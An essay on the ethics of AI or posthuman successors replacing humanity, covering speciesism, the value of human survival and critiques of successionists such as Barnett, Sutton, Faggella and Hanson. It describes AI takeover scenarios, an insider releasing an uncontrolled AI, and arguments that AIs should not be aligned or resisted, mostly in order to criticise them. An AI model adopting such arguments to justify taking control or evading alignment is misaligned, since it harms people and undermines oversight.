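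The argument fails without the easily overlooked claim that only the quality of lives matters. Giving equal weight to interests is a principle about how to treat beings who exist, and it leaves open which beings should exist. A couple who are fair to every child in the street may still want a child of their own, without thinking the neighbours' children matter less.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, uses similar reasoning against effective altruists who want to delay AI for safety. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and they often argue that a catastrophe that ended civilisation would destroy nearly all future value, so making one even slightly less likely is worth a long delay. Barnett agrees when the catastrophe is an asteroid, but he argues that civilisation would continue after an AI takeover and might contain vast numbers of happy minds.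 He concludes that people who find the two outcomes equally terrible must value the human species for its own sake, which a utilitarian shouldn't do.

Barnett is right that the outcomes differ, but the difference may not change what a utilitarian should do. Suppose that a human future is worth 100 units, and that an AI future is also worth 100 if the AIs are conscious and flourish, but nothing if they feel nothing. If there is a 70% chance that they are conscious, the AI future is worth 70 on average. A century's delay that cut the risk of a takeover from 10% to 5% would gain 0.05 × (100 − 70) = 1.5 units, compared with 5 units for the same reduction in the risk from an asteroid. If the future lasts a billion years, a century of it is worth only 0.00001 units, so the delay would still gain far more than it lost.

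So Barnett's argument works only if the AI future would be no worse than the human one on average. It isn't enough for that future to have some value. He says we know too little to assume it would be worse, and that people who assume so rarely give evidence. His critics reply that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the two civilisations are comparable. The critics have the stronger case for now, because we know that some humans have good lives and nobody knows whether any machine has ever had one. An impartial person can accept that reason for doubt, though better evidence could remove it.

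JKM (2026), in *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias*, argues more broadly that effective altruists who care about the far future overrate human survival, human control and the alignment of AI with human values. These are three of the four things that make a future human-centred. Humans might take factory farming to other planets or create digital minds that suffer. JKM guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that humanity has done more harm than good so far because of what it does to farmed animals.

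JKM would therefore spend more effort on making the future good and less on making sure that humans reach it. This could be sensible. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, would achieve 10% of what it could. The future is then worth 8% of the maximum on average. Guaranteeing survival would raise that to 10%, while guaranteeing a perfect future if humanity survives would raise it to 80%. This comparison leaves out how hard each would be to achieve, and it is much easier to say what would prevent a pandemic than what would produce a perfect civilisation.

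An impartial person could still work to keep humans alive and in charge if humans were more likely than AIs to end up treating everyone well. JKM finds this defence plausible. A commenter said instead that longtermists have a special bias towards humans and that this is good. JKM was disappointed and asked who could be impartial if effective altruists couldn't.

### Does loyalty to humans need a justification?

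The British philosopher Bernard Williams would have sided with the commenter. His essay "The Human Prejudice" is the best-known defence of favouring humans, and *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends it. Williams starts from the idea that the universe doesn't care about anything, so there is no cosmic scale on which humans could rank above or below other creatures. Humans do matter more *to us*, and Williams sees no mistake in that.

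Williams thinks we can't justify the preference by pointing to language and culture, since we value such things largely because we have them, and insects do amazing things too. But he also asks Singer's side to justify what they value. Philosophers who reject the human prejudice usually say that certain capacities matter, such as sentience, reason or moral agency. If these matter because we care about them, then being human matters too, since we also care about that. If these philosophers say the capacities are simply better, Williams suspects a leftover belief that our best qualities are "being cheered on by the universe".

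People who side with other animals can use this argument too. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a philosophy teacher's notes on the essay, points out that they also judge from a human point of view. They can start from the badness of suffering, as Williams starts from loyalty to humans, without believing that pain is bad from the point of view of the universe. Williams shows that we can favour humans without being confused about our place in the cosmos, but he doesn't show that Singer is confused.

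A racist could also say that white people simply matter more "to us". Williams knew of this comparison but thought the two attitudes rest on different kinds of reasons. Racists who defend themselves usually claim that other races are less intelligent or less moral, which is false. People who favour humans seldom offer this kind of excuse, and treat "it's a human being" as a reason in itself.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replies that this difference is an accident of history, since a racist could just as well treat whiteness as a basic reason and offer no further justification. Grau answers that Williams was describing how people actually think, and never claimed the difference was enough to clear humans of prejudice. That seems a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with a racist who reasons as Savulescu describes.

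Williams noticed another difference between racism and favouring humans over animals. Oppressed people eventually speak for themselves and demand to know why they count for less, but animals never will, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them. This difference could disappear if digital minds arrive. An uploaded woman could ask why her pain mattered less than her neighbour's, and if he replied that she wasn't one of us, he would sound very much like a racist.

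Loyalty to humans is most defensible when it has limits. Parents may pay for their own child's education and not a stranger's, but they may not steal a stranger's kidney for their child. Likewise, loyalty might allow us to save a human before a digital mind, or to want human descendants, without allowing us to torture or enslave anyone. Grau claims only that being human can matter morally, and leaves open when it matters and by how much.

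Even this modest loyalty has an ugly counterpart. Somebody who wants their country's future population to be white may never attack anyone, but most of us still think the wish is racist. Why is it any better to want the future population to be human? One answer is that the racist's wish insults people who already live in the country and whose children would be part of its future. As long as no conscious digital minds exist, the wish for a human future insults nobody in this way. This answer would be much weaker if such minds lived among us and wanted a future for their own kind.

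### Species or personhood?

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, once accepted Singer's charge that nearly all of us are speciesists, but he doubts it in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016). *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's report of the lecture on which the article is based, gives the example of Superman. He belongs to another species, but nobody thinks he matters less. Kagan thinks most of us care about *personhood* rather than species. Personhood roughly means being rational and aware of oneself as someone with a past and a future.

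Some humans are not persons in this sense, for example because of a severe brain injury at birth. Most people still think these humans matter more than a pig with similar abilities. Kagan explains this by extending the view to anyone who *might have been* a person. He calls the result "modal personism", but he is not confident that anyone can adequately defend it.

Kagan also thinks Singer hasn't shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice. According to GREEA's *Nouvelle publication de F. Jaquet, « What's Wrong with Speciesism »*, the philosopher François Jaquet reads this criticism as a dilemma about the principle of equal consideration. Suppose a drunk driver and his victim are in equal pain and there is one dose of morphine. Many people would give it to the victim. If the principle forbids this, the case is a counterexample, and many people will reject the principle. If it allows us to favour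 the victim because guilt is a relevant difference, then someone can say that species is a relevant difference too, and Singer is assuming what he set out to prove unless he gives a separate argument that it isn't.

Singer replies in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that Kagan misconstrues both the argument and the principle. He adds that Kagan's alternative resembles an already much-criticised view common among natural-law philosophers. On that view, a being counts for more if typical adults of its species are persons. McMahan objects in *On ‘Modal Personism’* that Kagan's view protects fewer humans than it appears to, because it covers only those who had the potential to become persons and lost it. Extending it to everyone who still has that potential, he argues, would have implausible implications for abortion and the status of certain animals.

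A more basic problem with using Kagan's view to defend a human future is that it gives us no reason to prefer human persons to artificial ones. If Superman counts fully, so does a digital mind with the same self-awareness. At most, Kagan could object to a future full of simple programs that feel pleasure but understand nothing. And if a person's interests count for more than a mouse's because the person has greater capacities, posthumans with far greater capacities might count for more than we do.

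He may also be too generous about our motives. In the experiments on sharing scarce medicine, most people saved a human before an equally capable chimpanzee, so many of them seem to care about species as well as personhood.

### The alien fleet

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet whose crews are as conscious as we are but mean to kill everyone. This looks like a clear case in which we should favour humans. Alexander wonders whether doing so is speciesist, and compares it to a Native American not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He thinks it would be very strange to call that man a racist.

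Alexander explains his reaction by appealing to the rights to life, liberty and property. We can test this explanation by reversing the story, so that a human fleet is on its way to exterminate a planet of peaceful aliens. The aliens would be entitled to fight back, and decent people on Earth would hope they succeeded. If we sided with the humans in the original story only because they were human, we ought to side with the human fleet here too. So the story supports a right not to be killed, and nothing in it restricts that right to humans. An impartial person can accept this right, which would also protect a peaceful digital mind from deletion.

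Williams also imagines aliens, wiser and better than us, who conclude that the universe would be improved by removing either our prejudices or humanity itself. He doubts that philosophers who value only capacities such as reason could explain why we shouldn't collaborate with them. Williams would appeal to loyalty to one's species, which he compares to a people's defence of its culture against a stronger neighbour. But if the aliens mean to kill us, a right to life explains our resistance just as well. To find out whether loyalty adds anything, we need versions of the story in which nobody's rights are at stake.

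| What the newcomers do | Whose rights do they violate? | What else might we object to? |
|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | Everyone's | The loss of humanity's future |
| Secretly make everyone infertile | Everyone's, since people have a right to control their own bodies | The loss of humanity's future |
| Trick people into not wanting children | Probably everyone's | The loss of humanity's future |
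| Settle distant galaxies and leave us ours | Nobody's, unless we already had a claim to those galaxies | Humans no longer control most of the universe |
| Inherit the Earth after humans freely choose to have no more children | Nobody's | The loss of humanity's future |

In the bottom row, nobody dies early or has to act against their will. Anyone who still objects must think humanity's continuation matters for some reason other than people's rights.

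### If humanity died out peacefully

Philosophers disagree about whether there would be anything wrong with human extinction. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes *Going Extinct*, the process of dying out, from *Being Extinct*, the state of affairs afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct is bad if it involves suffering or early death. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad because of what the world would then lack.

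The utilitarian Jan Narveson holds an equivalence view. He thinks there is nothing bad about everyone voluntarily remaining childless, and hence no duty to keep the species going. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Narveson cares about making people happy, whereas Sidgwick cared about how much happiness there is.

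However, Sidgwick was imagining an empty world. If happy digital minds took our place, a utilitarian like him would have little reason to object. For people who fear losing art or science, the objection would also depend on whether the digital minds carried them on. Torres cites Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not. By this definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without human extinction.

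In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The key difference seems to be that extinction would leave no one to come after them. Some philosophers think this matters because future people could live more flourishing lives. Others think humanity is a valuable thing that already exists and that we should conserve it, as G. A. Cohen would conserve an old church. Successors to humanity could live flourishing lives, but by definition they couldn't be the thing we wanted to conserve.

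The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives the fullest account of why we might want to conserve humanity. In a passage that Torres quotes, he argues that there is almost a conceptual connection between valuing something and wanting it to last. Someone who claimed to love choral singing but didn't mind if it ended next year would not really love it. When humanity disappears, Scheffler points out, so do graceful dancing, intimate friendship, hilarious jokes and every other human activity we value. He also thinks people who knew extinction was imminent would become despondent and stop caring about much of what now gives their lives value.

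The despair Scheffler describes harms people who are alive at the time, so it counts even on an equivalence view. The last generation might also have nobody to look after them in old age. But successors could look after them, and might give them some reason not to despair. For example, a scientist who knew that digital colleagues would finish her work could die as contentedly as one with human students.

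Scheffler's point about wanting things to last is more general, though it may support a human future less than it seems to. Most of the things on his list could survive without us if digital minds told jokes and made friends. Someone who values friendship has a reason to want it to last, but needs a separate reason to want the friends to be human. Many people have one, because they love this particular species and its history, as they might love a country. But that love gives reasons mainly to the people who feel it, and a digital mind that had never met a human wouldn't be making a mistake if it didn't share it.

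Valuing humanity over and above the people in it also carries a danger. Fanciullo argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) that views which give humanity's existence extra value will inevitably face conflicts. Suppose the species could continue only if all future humans led miserable lives. Creating those people for the sake of the species would be monstrous. Scheffler's supporters can reply that humanity's value is limited and that enough misery outweighs it, but they then have to accept that enough happiness among our successors might outweigh it too.

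### Two arguments about replacement

The claim that AI must not replace us could mean that AI must not kill anybody, or that there should always be human beings. People often defend one of these claims with arguments for the other. In the alien fleet example, our horror at being killed looks like an objection to who would live on Earth afterwards. Barnett tries to separate the two claims. He thinks it would be a moral disaster for everyone now alive to die, even if the AIs that replaced us were just as valuable.

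But he also thinks concern for people now alive is a reason to hurry. An AI powerful enough to threaten extinction could probably cure many diseases, perhaps including ageing, and everyone who died during a delay would miss the cure. He thinks speeding up is the more pragmatic personal choice for somebody who puts the risk of extinction below about 15%.

A rough count of deaths suggests otherwise. A 15% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to about 1.2 billion deaths on average. About 60 million people now die each year, so even if AI would immediately end all death, a delay of up to twenty years would be worth it if it removed the risk, and up to ten years if it halved the risk. This calculation ignores how old people are when they die, and everyone not yet born. It also matters who chooses. A man of 80 may reasonably take a 15% risk of death for the chance of a cure, but he isn't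 entitled to take that risk on behalf of his grandchildren.

### Could human extinction be a good thing?

Some philosophers think that Being Extinct would be an improvement. Torres calls them pro-extinctionists and notes that nearly all of them oppose killing anyone. David Benatar, for example, believes that coming into existence always harms us, but he accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Mogensen examines the main arguments for this kind of view. He finds them troubling but still believes that extinction would be very bad.

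The most common argument against favouring a human future is that humans do terrible harm to animals, and JKM agrees that they do. Mogensen replies that the harm might not continue. People accepted slavery for thousands of years, then nearly all came to reject it relatively suddenly. A similar change could end factory farming.

Humans also destroy the habitats of wild animals. Whether that makes things worse depends on how good the animals' lives are, and Mogensen suspects that many contain more hunger, disease and fear than happiness. But even if their lives were only just worth living, enough of them could add up to more welfare than ours. With invented numbers, 10 billion excellent human lives at 100 units each come to 1 trillion units, while 2 trillion wild animal lives at 1 unit each come to 2 trillion. If the animals could live only in our absence, a utilitarian who adds up welfare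 would have to conclude that the world would be better without us.

This is a version of what philosophers call the *repugnant conclusion*, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. Mogensen suggests that we can avoid it by denying that any number of small pleasures could outweigh the best human lives, with their autonomy, meaning and knowledge of deep truths. This may give us a reason to favour humans over animals, but it could also favour digital minds over humans, because their knowledge and friendships might be as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a sparrow's.

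Another argument is that some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness can make up for it. Any long human future will probably contain such suffering, so an empty world would be better. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen’s “The weight of suffering”* quotes Mogensen as saying that the view's biggest drawback is that it seems to support extinction. That is a good reason to reject the view only if we are already confident that extinction would be bad. The view also gives no reason to prefer humans to machines, since the best future with anyone in it would belong to whichever minds could avoid extreme suffering, and engineers might be able to build such minds.

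None of this supports an extinction caused by AI that went wrong. Mogensen points out that a machine that turned the Earth into paperclips would kill the animals too. AIs with other goals would not need to eat meat, so factory farming might end, but he doesn't know whether wild animals would be better off.

Nobody knows how many philosophers hold each of these views. In July 2021, Torres launched a survey of roughly 50 questions on the subject, open to philosophy professors and students. Torres has apparently never published the sample size or the results. Torres's 2025 CV lists several papers on extinction, but none that reports the survey's findings.

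One respondent asked whether "good", in a question about a world without humanity, meant good in itself or better than a world with us in it. In the comments on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a utilitarian complained that many questions required predictions that nobody is qualified to make. Torres explained there that most questions were about an extinction that leaves no successors, while some were about *Homo sapiens* turning into a new posthuman species. So even complete results might have told us little about replacement by AIs built from scratch.

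### Are utilitarians at AI companies a danger?

An essay in AI Frontiers argues that utilitarian beliefs inside AI companies put humanity at risk. It criticises total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total happiness minus total suffering. If AIs could turn electricity into happiness far more efficiently than humans can, a total utilitarian would want to give them nearly everything. Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of all resources and humans get the rest, which the essay likens to keeping us in a terrarium.

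The essay concedes that utilitarians at these companies may not want humans to die out, but raises a concern about what they would do if they had to choose. Suppose the public voted to keep humans in charge of everything, and an employee believed that this would deprive trillions of future AIs of happiness. The employee might release an AI that could take control, accepting some risk of human extinction.

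The evidence that many people would do this is thin. The essay quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and about another 5% because they expect it to be fitter to survive. These figures are his impressions, not survey results. The essay also lists marriages and shared houses among prominent people in AI, which shows that they know each other but not what they would do. Nine days earlier, JKM had accused effective altruists, the group that worries AI Frontiers most, of caring too much about human survival.

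Utilitarians also have reasons of their own to oppose an AI takeover. The deaths of the eight billion people alive today would be an enormous loss on their own theory. They can't be sure that AIs feel anything, and nobody could undo a takeover, so they have a strong reason to wait and find out. They also have good reasons to obey the vote, since people who break the rules for the greater good are often wrong about what it is, and an employee who acts alone has nobody to correct the mistake.

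They would also give up very little by sharing with humans. If civilisation eventually reached a billion galaxies, the human share of 0.01% would be 100,000 galaxies. A utilitarian like Narveson, who thinks we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create happy new ones, has no reason to replace anyone with blissful AIs that don't yet exist.

But most of these answers depend on the facts. AI Frontiers is right that a total utilitarian who became certain that AIs were conscious and vastly happier than us, and who could save only one group, would have to let the humans die. People who think humans have a right not to be killed, whatever the effect on total happiness, can rule this out in advance, while a total utilitarian can only say that the choice is very unlikely to arise.

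The essay recommends Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. This is close to Williams's loyalty, except that it depends on individual relationships rather than species. It therefore protects humans less than its supporters might hope, because a lonely man may be much more closely connected to the AI he talks to every evening than to a human stranger.

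## What would a non-human future have to keep to be a good one?

Most people who would accept some futures without human beings would reject others, such as a galaxy of paperclips. They have proposed quite different standards for a good non-human future, which two invented cases make easier to compare.

In the first case, everyone has uploaded and the last biological human has died of old age. Billions of uploads live in virtual cities, where they fall in love, quarrel and write poems. In the second, people linked their brains to computers and to each other until only one mind was left. It feels constant bliss, has nobody to talk to and writes nothing. In both cases, everybody took part freely, and the uploads and the merged mind are conscious.

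Someone who thinks only feelings matter could easily prefer the merged mind, especially if its bliss counts for as much as that of the billions who joined it. Most people would probably prefer the uploads, but it is harder to say exactly what the merged mind lacks.

### The Shakespeare test

In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist and writer Hoel (2022) argues that longtermists should care as much about keeping humanity human as about preventing extinction. He admits that "human" is subjective, so he proposes asking whether a future civilisation still reflects aspects of Shakespeare's work and could still appreciate it. If the answer to both is no, he thinks, parents, lovers and enemies must have changed so much that Shakespeare has nothing to say about them.

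Hoel applies the test to four futures. He names each after a figurehead, who wouldn't necessarily have wanted it.

- *Nietzsche.* Rich parents design their children's genes for intelligence, looks and competitiveness. The children grow up gorgeous and brilliant, and despise everybody else. To them Shakespeare is just another Neanderthal.
- *Turing.* Highly intelligent AIs take over, but they feel nothing.
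- *Teilhard de Chardin.* Human minds join into a global brain, as this Jesuit scientist hoped, and individual experience disappears into a single stream of consciousness.
- *Shakespeare.* People settle other planets, try new kinds of politics and perhaps stop dying, but they remain recognisably human.

The argument for the first future uses a formula from evolutionary biology. A gene for altruism can spread among relatives if rb > c, where r is how closely the altruist is related to those who benefit, b is the benefit to them and c is the cost to the altruist. Some biologists add a benefit to the whole group, Be, which makes the condition rb + Be > c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gene for generosity has a cost (c) of 2, a benefit to relatives (rb) of 1 and a benefit to the group (Be) of 3. The group is better off with the gene, since 1 + 3 is more than 2, but parents who design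 a child for the child's own advantage will leave it out.

This assumes that parents want selfish children. But parents have to live with their children and may rely on them in old age. People also seem more willing to increase other people's kindness than their own, which is some reason to expect parents to choose kindness for their children.

Hoel's worry about the second future comes from the philosopher John Searle's 1980 "Chinese Room" thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers notes in Chinese by following a rulebook. People outside think someone in the room understands them, but the man doesn't. Hoel cites a 2020 survey in which fewer than 18% of philosophers thought the room understands Chinese. A reader commented on his essay that a single neuron doesn't understand anything either, and that the question is whether the whole system does. Hoel claims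 only that intelligent machines *can* be unconscious. If the uploads in the first test case were unconscious, he would say they appreciate Shakespeare about as much as a wall spray-painted with "I LOVE SHAKESPEARE" does.

If they are conscious, they should pass. Some plots would puzzle them, since a mind with a backup might not understand why Romeo's death is permanent. But an audience doesn't have to share a play's assumptions to enjoy it. In the 1950s the anthropologist Laura Bohannan told *Hamlet* to elders of the Tiv people in West Africa. They thought that Claudius was right to marry his brother's widow, and that the ghost was probably an omen sent by a witch. They liked the story anyway, and offered to explain to her what it really meant.

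The merged mind almost certainly fails. It has no lovers or enemies, so nothing in its life resembles the plays. It may remember every performance its members ever saw, and it might understand *King Lear* perfectly but still not care about it.

The test measures how human a future is, not how good it is. Hoel admits that the fourth future is a horror too, because it could include racism, religious wars and another holocaust, but he prefers it because humans love far more than they kill. A civilisation can also fail part of the test by improving. If jealousy vanished, *Othello* might become as baffling as a treatise on the four humours, and some people would think that worth it. The same reader who commented on Hoel's essay would go much further. He blames human nature for the destruction of other species and for our habit of ignoring distant disasters, and thinks the best hope of saving humanity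 may be to make it less human.

### Can we judge a future that we don't understand?

Another of Hoel's reasons for wanting the future to stay human is that we couldn't judge it otherwise. He asks what murder would mean to a digital consciousness that can copy itself without limit. Applying our ethics to such a being would be as absurd as applying it to lions. He thinks that the further a civilisation moves from ours, the less certain our moral judgements of it become, until we can say nothing interesting about it.

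But he calls the second and third futures horrors, and says we should view unconscious AIs as "abominations". He can't consistently condemn inhuman futures if nobody can judge them.

Judging a non-human future is easier if we separate how its inhabitants behave from how well their lives go. We don't blame a lion for killing a zebra, but we know that a lion with a broken leg is badly off. Similarly, a future of endless agony would be bad however strange its inhabitants were. We may not know whether deleting one of a million identical copies counts as murder, but we know that torturing all of them would be terrible.

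The future without consciousness is even easier to judge, because nobody in it has a life that could go well or badly. It is the worst of Hoel's futures mostly because all experience is lost, and we can see that without understanding the machines' ethics.

The merged mind is harder to judge. Its bliss is good as far as it goes, but we can't tell whether its inner life contains something better than friendship or is only a pleasant blank. Someone could reasonably call the merger a horror because we would lose everyone and everything we love, but that judgement is about our loss and doesn't show that the merged mind's existence is bad.

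If we couldn't compare human lives with inhuman ones, transhumanism would also be harder to defend. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) holds that the only morally compelling answer to his title question is that posthumanity would be better than present humanity, but he questions the argument built on that answer. The argument requires comparing the two kinds of life, which nobody can do if Hoel is right and the posthumans are strange enough. The sensible response to a future that nobody can compare with ours would be to avoid entering it irreversibly, without claiming to know that it is awful.

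### Minds that needn't resemble ours

Scott Alexander's standard in Astral Codex Ten allows for stranger successors. He hopes they would be conscious, distinct individuals with art, science, philosophy and curiosity. His other condition, as with the alien fleet, is that they don't take over by force.

Alexander wants our successors to have art of their own, but he doesn't require that we be able to understand it. In his optimistic story, the art of the future may be as incomprehensible to us as James Joyce's *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. He could be content with such a civilisation even if it found Shakespeare unbearably simple and so failed Hoel's test, which requires some continuity with our art.

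Some items on Alexander's list would probably appear in any advanced civilisation. Even a paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make more paperclips, would have to study physics to make them efficiently. Art is less secure. Alexander shares the worries that it may be mostly a way of showing off and that selection could remove it, and he suspects that music is only a by-product of other features of the human brain.

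He is also uncertain whether AIs would be individuals. Millions of instances of the same system already run at the same time, but he doesn't know whether a large group of them working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind.

The uploads meet all of Alexander's conditions if they are curious as well as poetic. The merged mind is conscious and used no force, but it isn't a society of individuals and has no art. We don't know whether it is curious. A mind in permanent bliss might not be, since people often investigate things because something bothers them.

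Alexander's list of conditions leaves out kindness. A civilisation of conscious, artistic and curious individuals who tormented each other for fun would meet every condition, as long as it had replaced us peacefully. Alexander presumably wouldn't welcome that future, and the robots in his optimistic story remember humans fondly. But the omission is strange, because people in Riis and colleagues' studies thought kindness was the trait most fundamental to who they are.

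### What happens if one value is missing?

Any list of what to keep may omit something important. In the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a single omission can ruin a future. He thinks the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail, though he doesn't require those minds to be human.

His best-known example is boredom, by which he means our desire not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind that has inherited every human value except this one. It works out which experience is best, with love, beauty and discovery in perfect proportions, and then replays it until the end of time.

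To illustrate how much value could be lost, suppose the perfect experience lasts an hour and the mind replays it for a million years, or about 8.8 billion hours. If only the first hour adds value, the whole million years are worth no more than that hour. An ordinary human life of 80 years, with about 470,000 waking hours, might well contain more value.

This result depends on repeats being worth nothing. If each repeat is worth a thousandth of the first hour, the million years are worth about as much as 8.8 million new hours, far more than one human life. Still, that is only 0.1% of what the same period would be worth if every hour were new and just as good. Someone who thinks bliss is equally good every time will say nothing was lost, so the example persuades only people who already value variety.

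Yudkowsky has compared the problem to dialling a telephone number. If you get nine of the ten digits right, you don't reach someone who is 90% like the person you wanted.

Human lives don't seem that fragile. Some people get no pleasure from music, and others never feel bored by routine, yet their lives can be excellent. The danger probably comes from combining a missing value with great power. Someone who is never bored will still be interrupted by hunger, tiredness and friends. A mind that can rearrange the whole world to suit its preferences has no such interruptions, so whatever it doesn't care about is likely to disappear.

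The uploads are copies of human brains, so they start with human values and do well by Yudkowsky's standard unless they later edit away something that matters. The merged mind may have kept a good deal of human value if it is always exploring and finding new things to enjoy, but if it feels the same bliss forever, it is the mind in Yudkowsky's example.

### Worthy successors

Some successionists have strict requirements for what replaces us, though they are often accused of not caring. Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about what should follow humanity, has popularised the idea of a *worthy successor*, an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He argues, roughly, that life is valuable because it has gained new powers and richer experience as it developed from microbes to humans, and that it would be an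 odd coincidence if this process had peaked with us. He concludes that we should aim to create something that carries the process further. For him, two signs of a worthy successor are that it is conscious and that it keeps developing new abilities.

This excludes the paperclip maximiser, since it is unconscious. It also implies, uncomfortably, that if the uploads spend eternity writing sonnets and never develop further, they may be less worthy than a merged mind that keeps growing, though a merged mind that only sits in its bliss would do badly.

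The main objection is that greater powers don't make a being better. A successor could become more capable every year without becoming any kinder, as human empires have sometimes done. Our approval is also a poor test of whether a successor is worthy, since a mind that capable could probably get us to approve of it, as the AIs do in the Descendants scenario.

One of Faggella's guests appears to ask for less. *Martin Rees*, The Trajectory's interview with the British astronomer, presents his view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Rees believes that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of life designed by intelligent beings. If consciousness were enough, both test cases would pass, but so would a civilisation of conscious minds in constant pain. And even if a being's consciousness gives us a reason to treat it well, we usually think we can do that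 without stepping aside, just as we can treat other people well without giving up our houses to those who would like to live in them.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Robin Hanson takes a friendly view of AIs because, he argues, they are literally our descendants. He observes that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he says, a descendant is something that an earlier thing caused and that shares the earlier thing's features, including its tendency to produce more of the same. DNA is only one way to pass features on. Human evolution has depended mainly on culture for hundreds of thousands of years, and AIs are now inheriting as much of our culture as they can.

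This definition is broad enough to include novels and computer viruses. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, Hanson counts those pebbles as your descendants too, though not valuable ones, because they share few features with you and soon stop. In his view, the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of your features, need your support most, do least harm to your other descendants, and are likely to spread in many different circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs would do well on these measures.

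Several readers objected that this doesn't show why anyone should care about AI descendants. One wrote that people care about their children because of instinct and tradition, and that neither has led us to feel the same about machines. Another thought that people love particular human beings, and humanity for what its members share, but rarely value descendants just for being descendants. These replies seem right, because a woman who learned that her nephew was technically an "ancestor" in some general biological theory wouldn't start treating him like her grandmother.

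Hanson's own third measure creates a further problem. AIs that pushed aside our biological children would greatly harm our other descendants, so by that measure they would deserve much less indulgence than AIs that left room for our children.

*Why I am not a successionist* challenges the comparison with ordinary descent more directly, using a thought experiment. Suppose chimpanzees had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the planet. This seems quite unlike humans evolving from apes, even if the llamas run the world well.

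The example is too easy because sterilising the chimpanzees wrongs them whatever happens afterwards. In a fairer version, the chimpanzees would choose to die out, and the llamas would learn everything from them, including how to make tools and look after friends, since Hanson's claim is about AIs that learn from humans. The llamas would then look more like adopted children. Some people will still feel that the chimpanzees' line has ended, while others will be glad that their way of life has continued, and neither group can use Hanson's theory to decide what to value.

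The uploads are his descendants by any definition, because they inherit human minds almost whole. The merged mind also inherits a great deal, but if it has no wish to spread or reproduce, the lineage ends with it.

### From what will happen to what should happen

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a method by which machines learn from trial and error), makes a simpler argument. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that succession to AI is inevitable, that the machines may "displace us from existence", and that "we should not resist". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons to expect succession, either by AI or by augmented humans:

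1. Humanity has no single government or shared view that could decide how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

Each of Sutton's four claims is a prediction or an observation. The first and fourth are debatable, because countries could agree to limit AI even without a world government, and the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. Even if all four are true, they show only that succession will happen. To conclude that we shouldn't resist it, Sutton needs to add either that the winners will be better than us or that resistance is pointless.

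Winning isn't evidence of being better. Smallpox spread successfully for centuries, but that was no reason to help it. Carlsmith's "locusts", which want only to grow and consume, might likewise beat every civilisation that spent time enjoying itself.

The biologist T. H. Huxley made this point in an 1893 lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. Although he was one of Darwin's fiercest defenders, he argued that a society makes moral progress by fighting the process that produced it, not by imitating it. Hanson's argument needs the same warning, since it begins with the fact that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants. Evolved creatures also tend to steal food, so the fact that a tendency evolved doesn't show that it is good.

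Resistance isn't obviously pointless, either. A doctor who saves a 30-year-old hasn't wasted her time just because the patient will die eventually. Even if something will replace us in the end, people could still influence when that happens and what the successor is like. Billions of uploads writing poems would be a very different result from a cloud of paperclips. Sutton's four reasons don't favour either, so his argument doesn't provide a standard for judging the test cases.

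In a passage that Torres quotes, Sigal Samuel of Vox describes a more moral version of successionism, which holds that AIs could become our moral superiors and that it would therefore be wrong to keep them down or even to align them with human values. That would give us a reason to welcome AIs that replace us, but we have only our own values to judge whether they are morally superior. If Yudkowsky is right that values don't automatically come with intelligence, an AI that nobody aligned is more likely to have strange aims than superior ones. A morally better being would also presumably hesitate to replace people who wanted to stay. Alexander suggests that creating successors we could be proud of takes the same work as making AIs we could trust to decide humanity's fate, so successionists have no reason to skip that work.

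### Humanity without a blueprint

Hoel thinks humans have a fundamental nature that the future should preserve. The philosopher Shannon Vallor defends humanity without assuming this. In her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), she draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who held that human beings have no fixed nature to fulfil and have to make themselves. On this view, people can keep deciding who to become. Vallor worries that AI, which learns from records of what people have already done, could keep us repeating our past if we let it choose for us.

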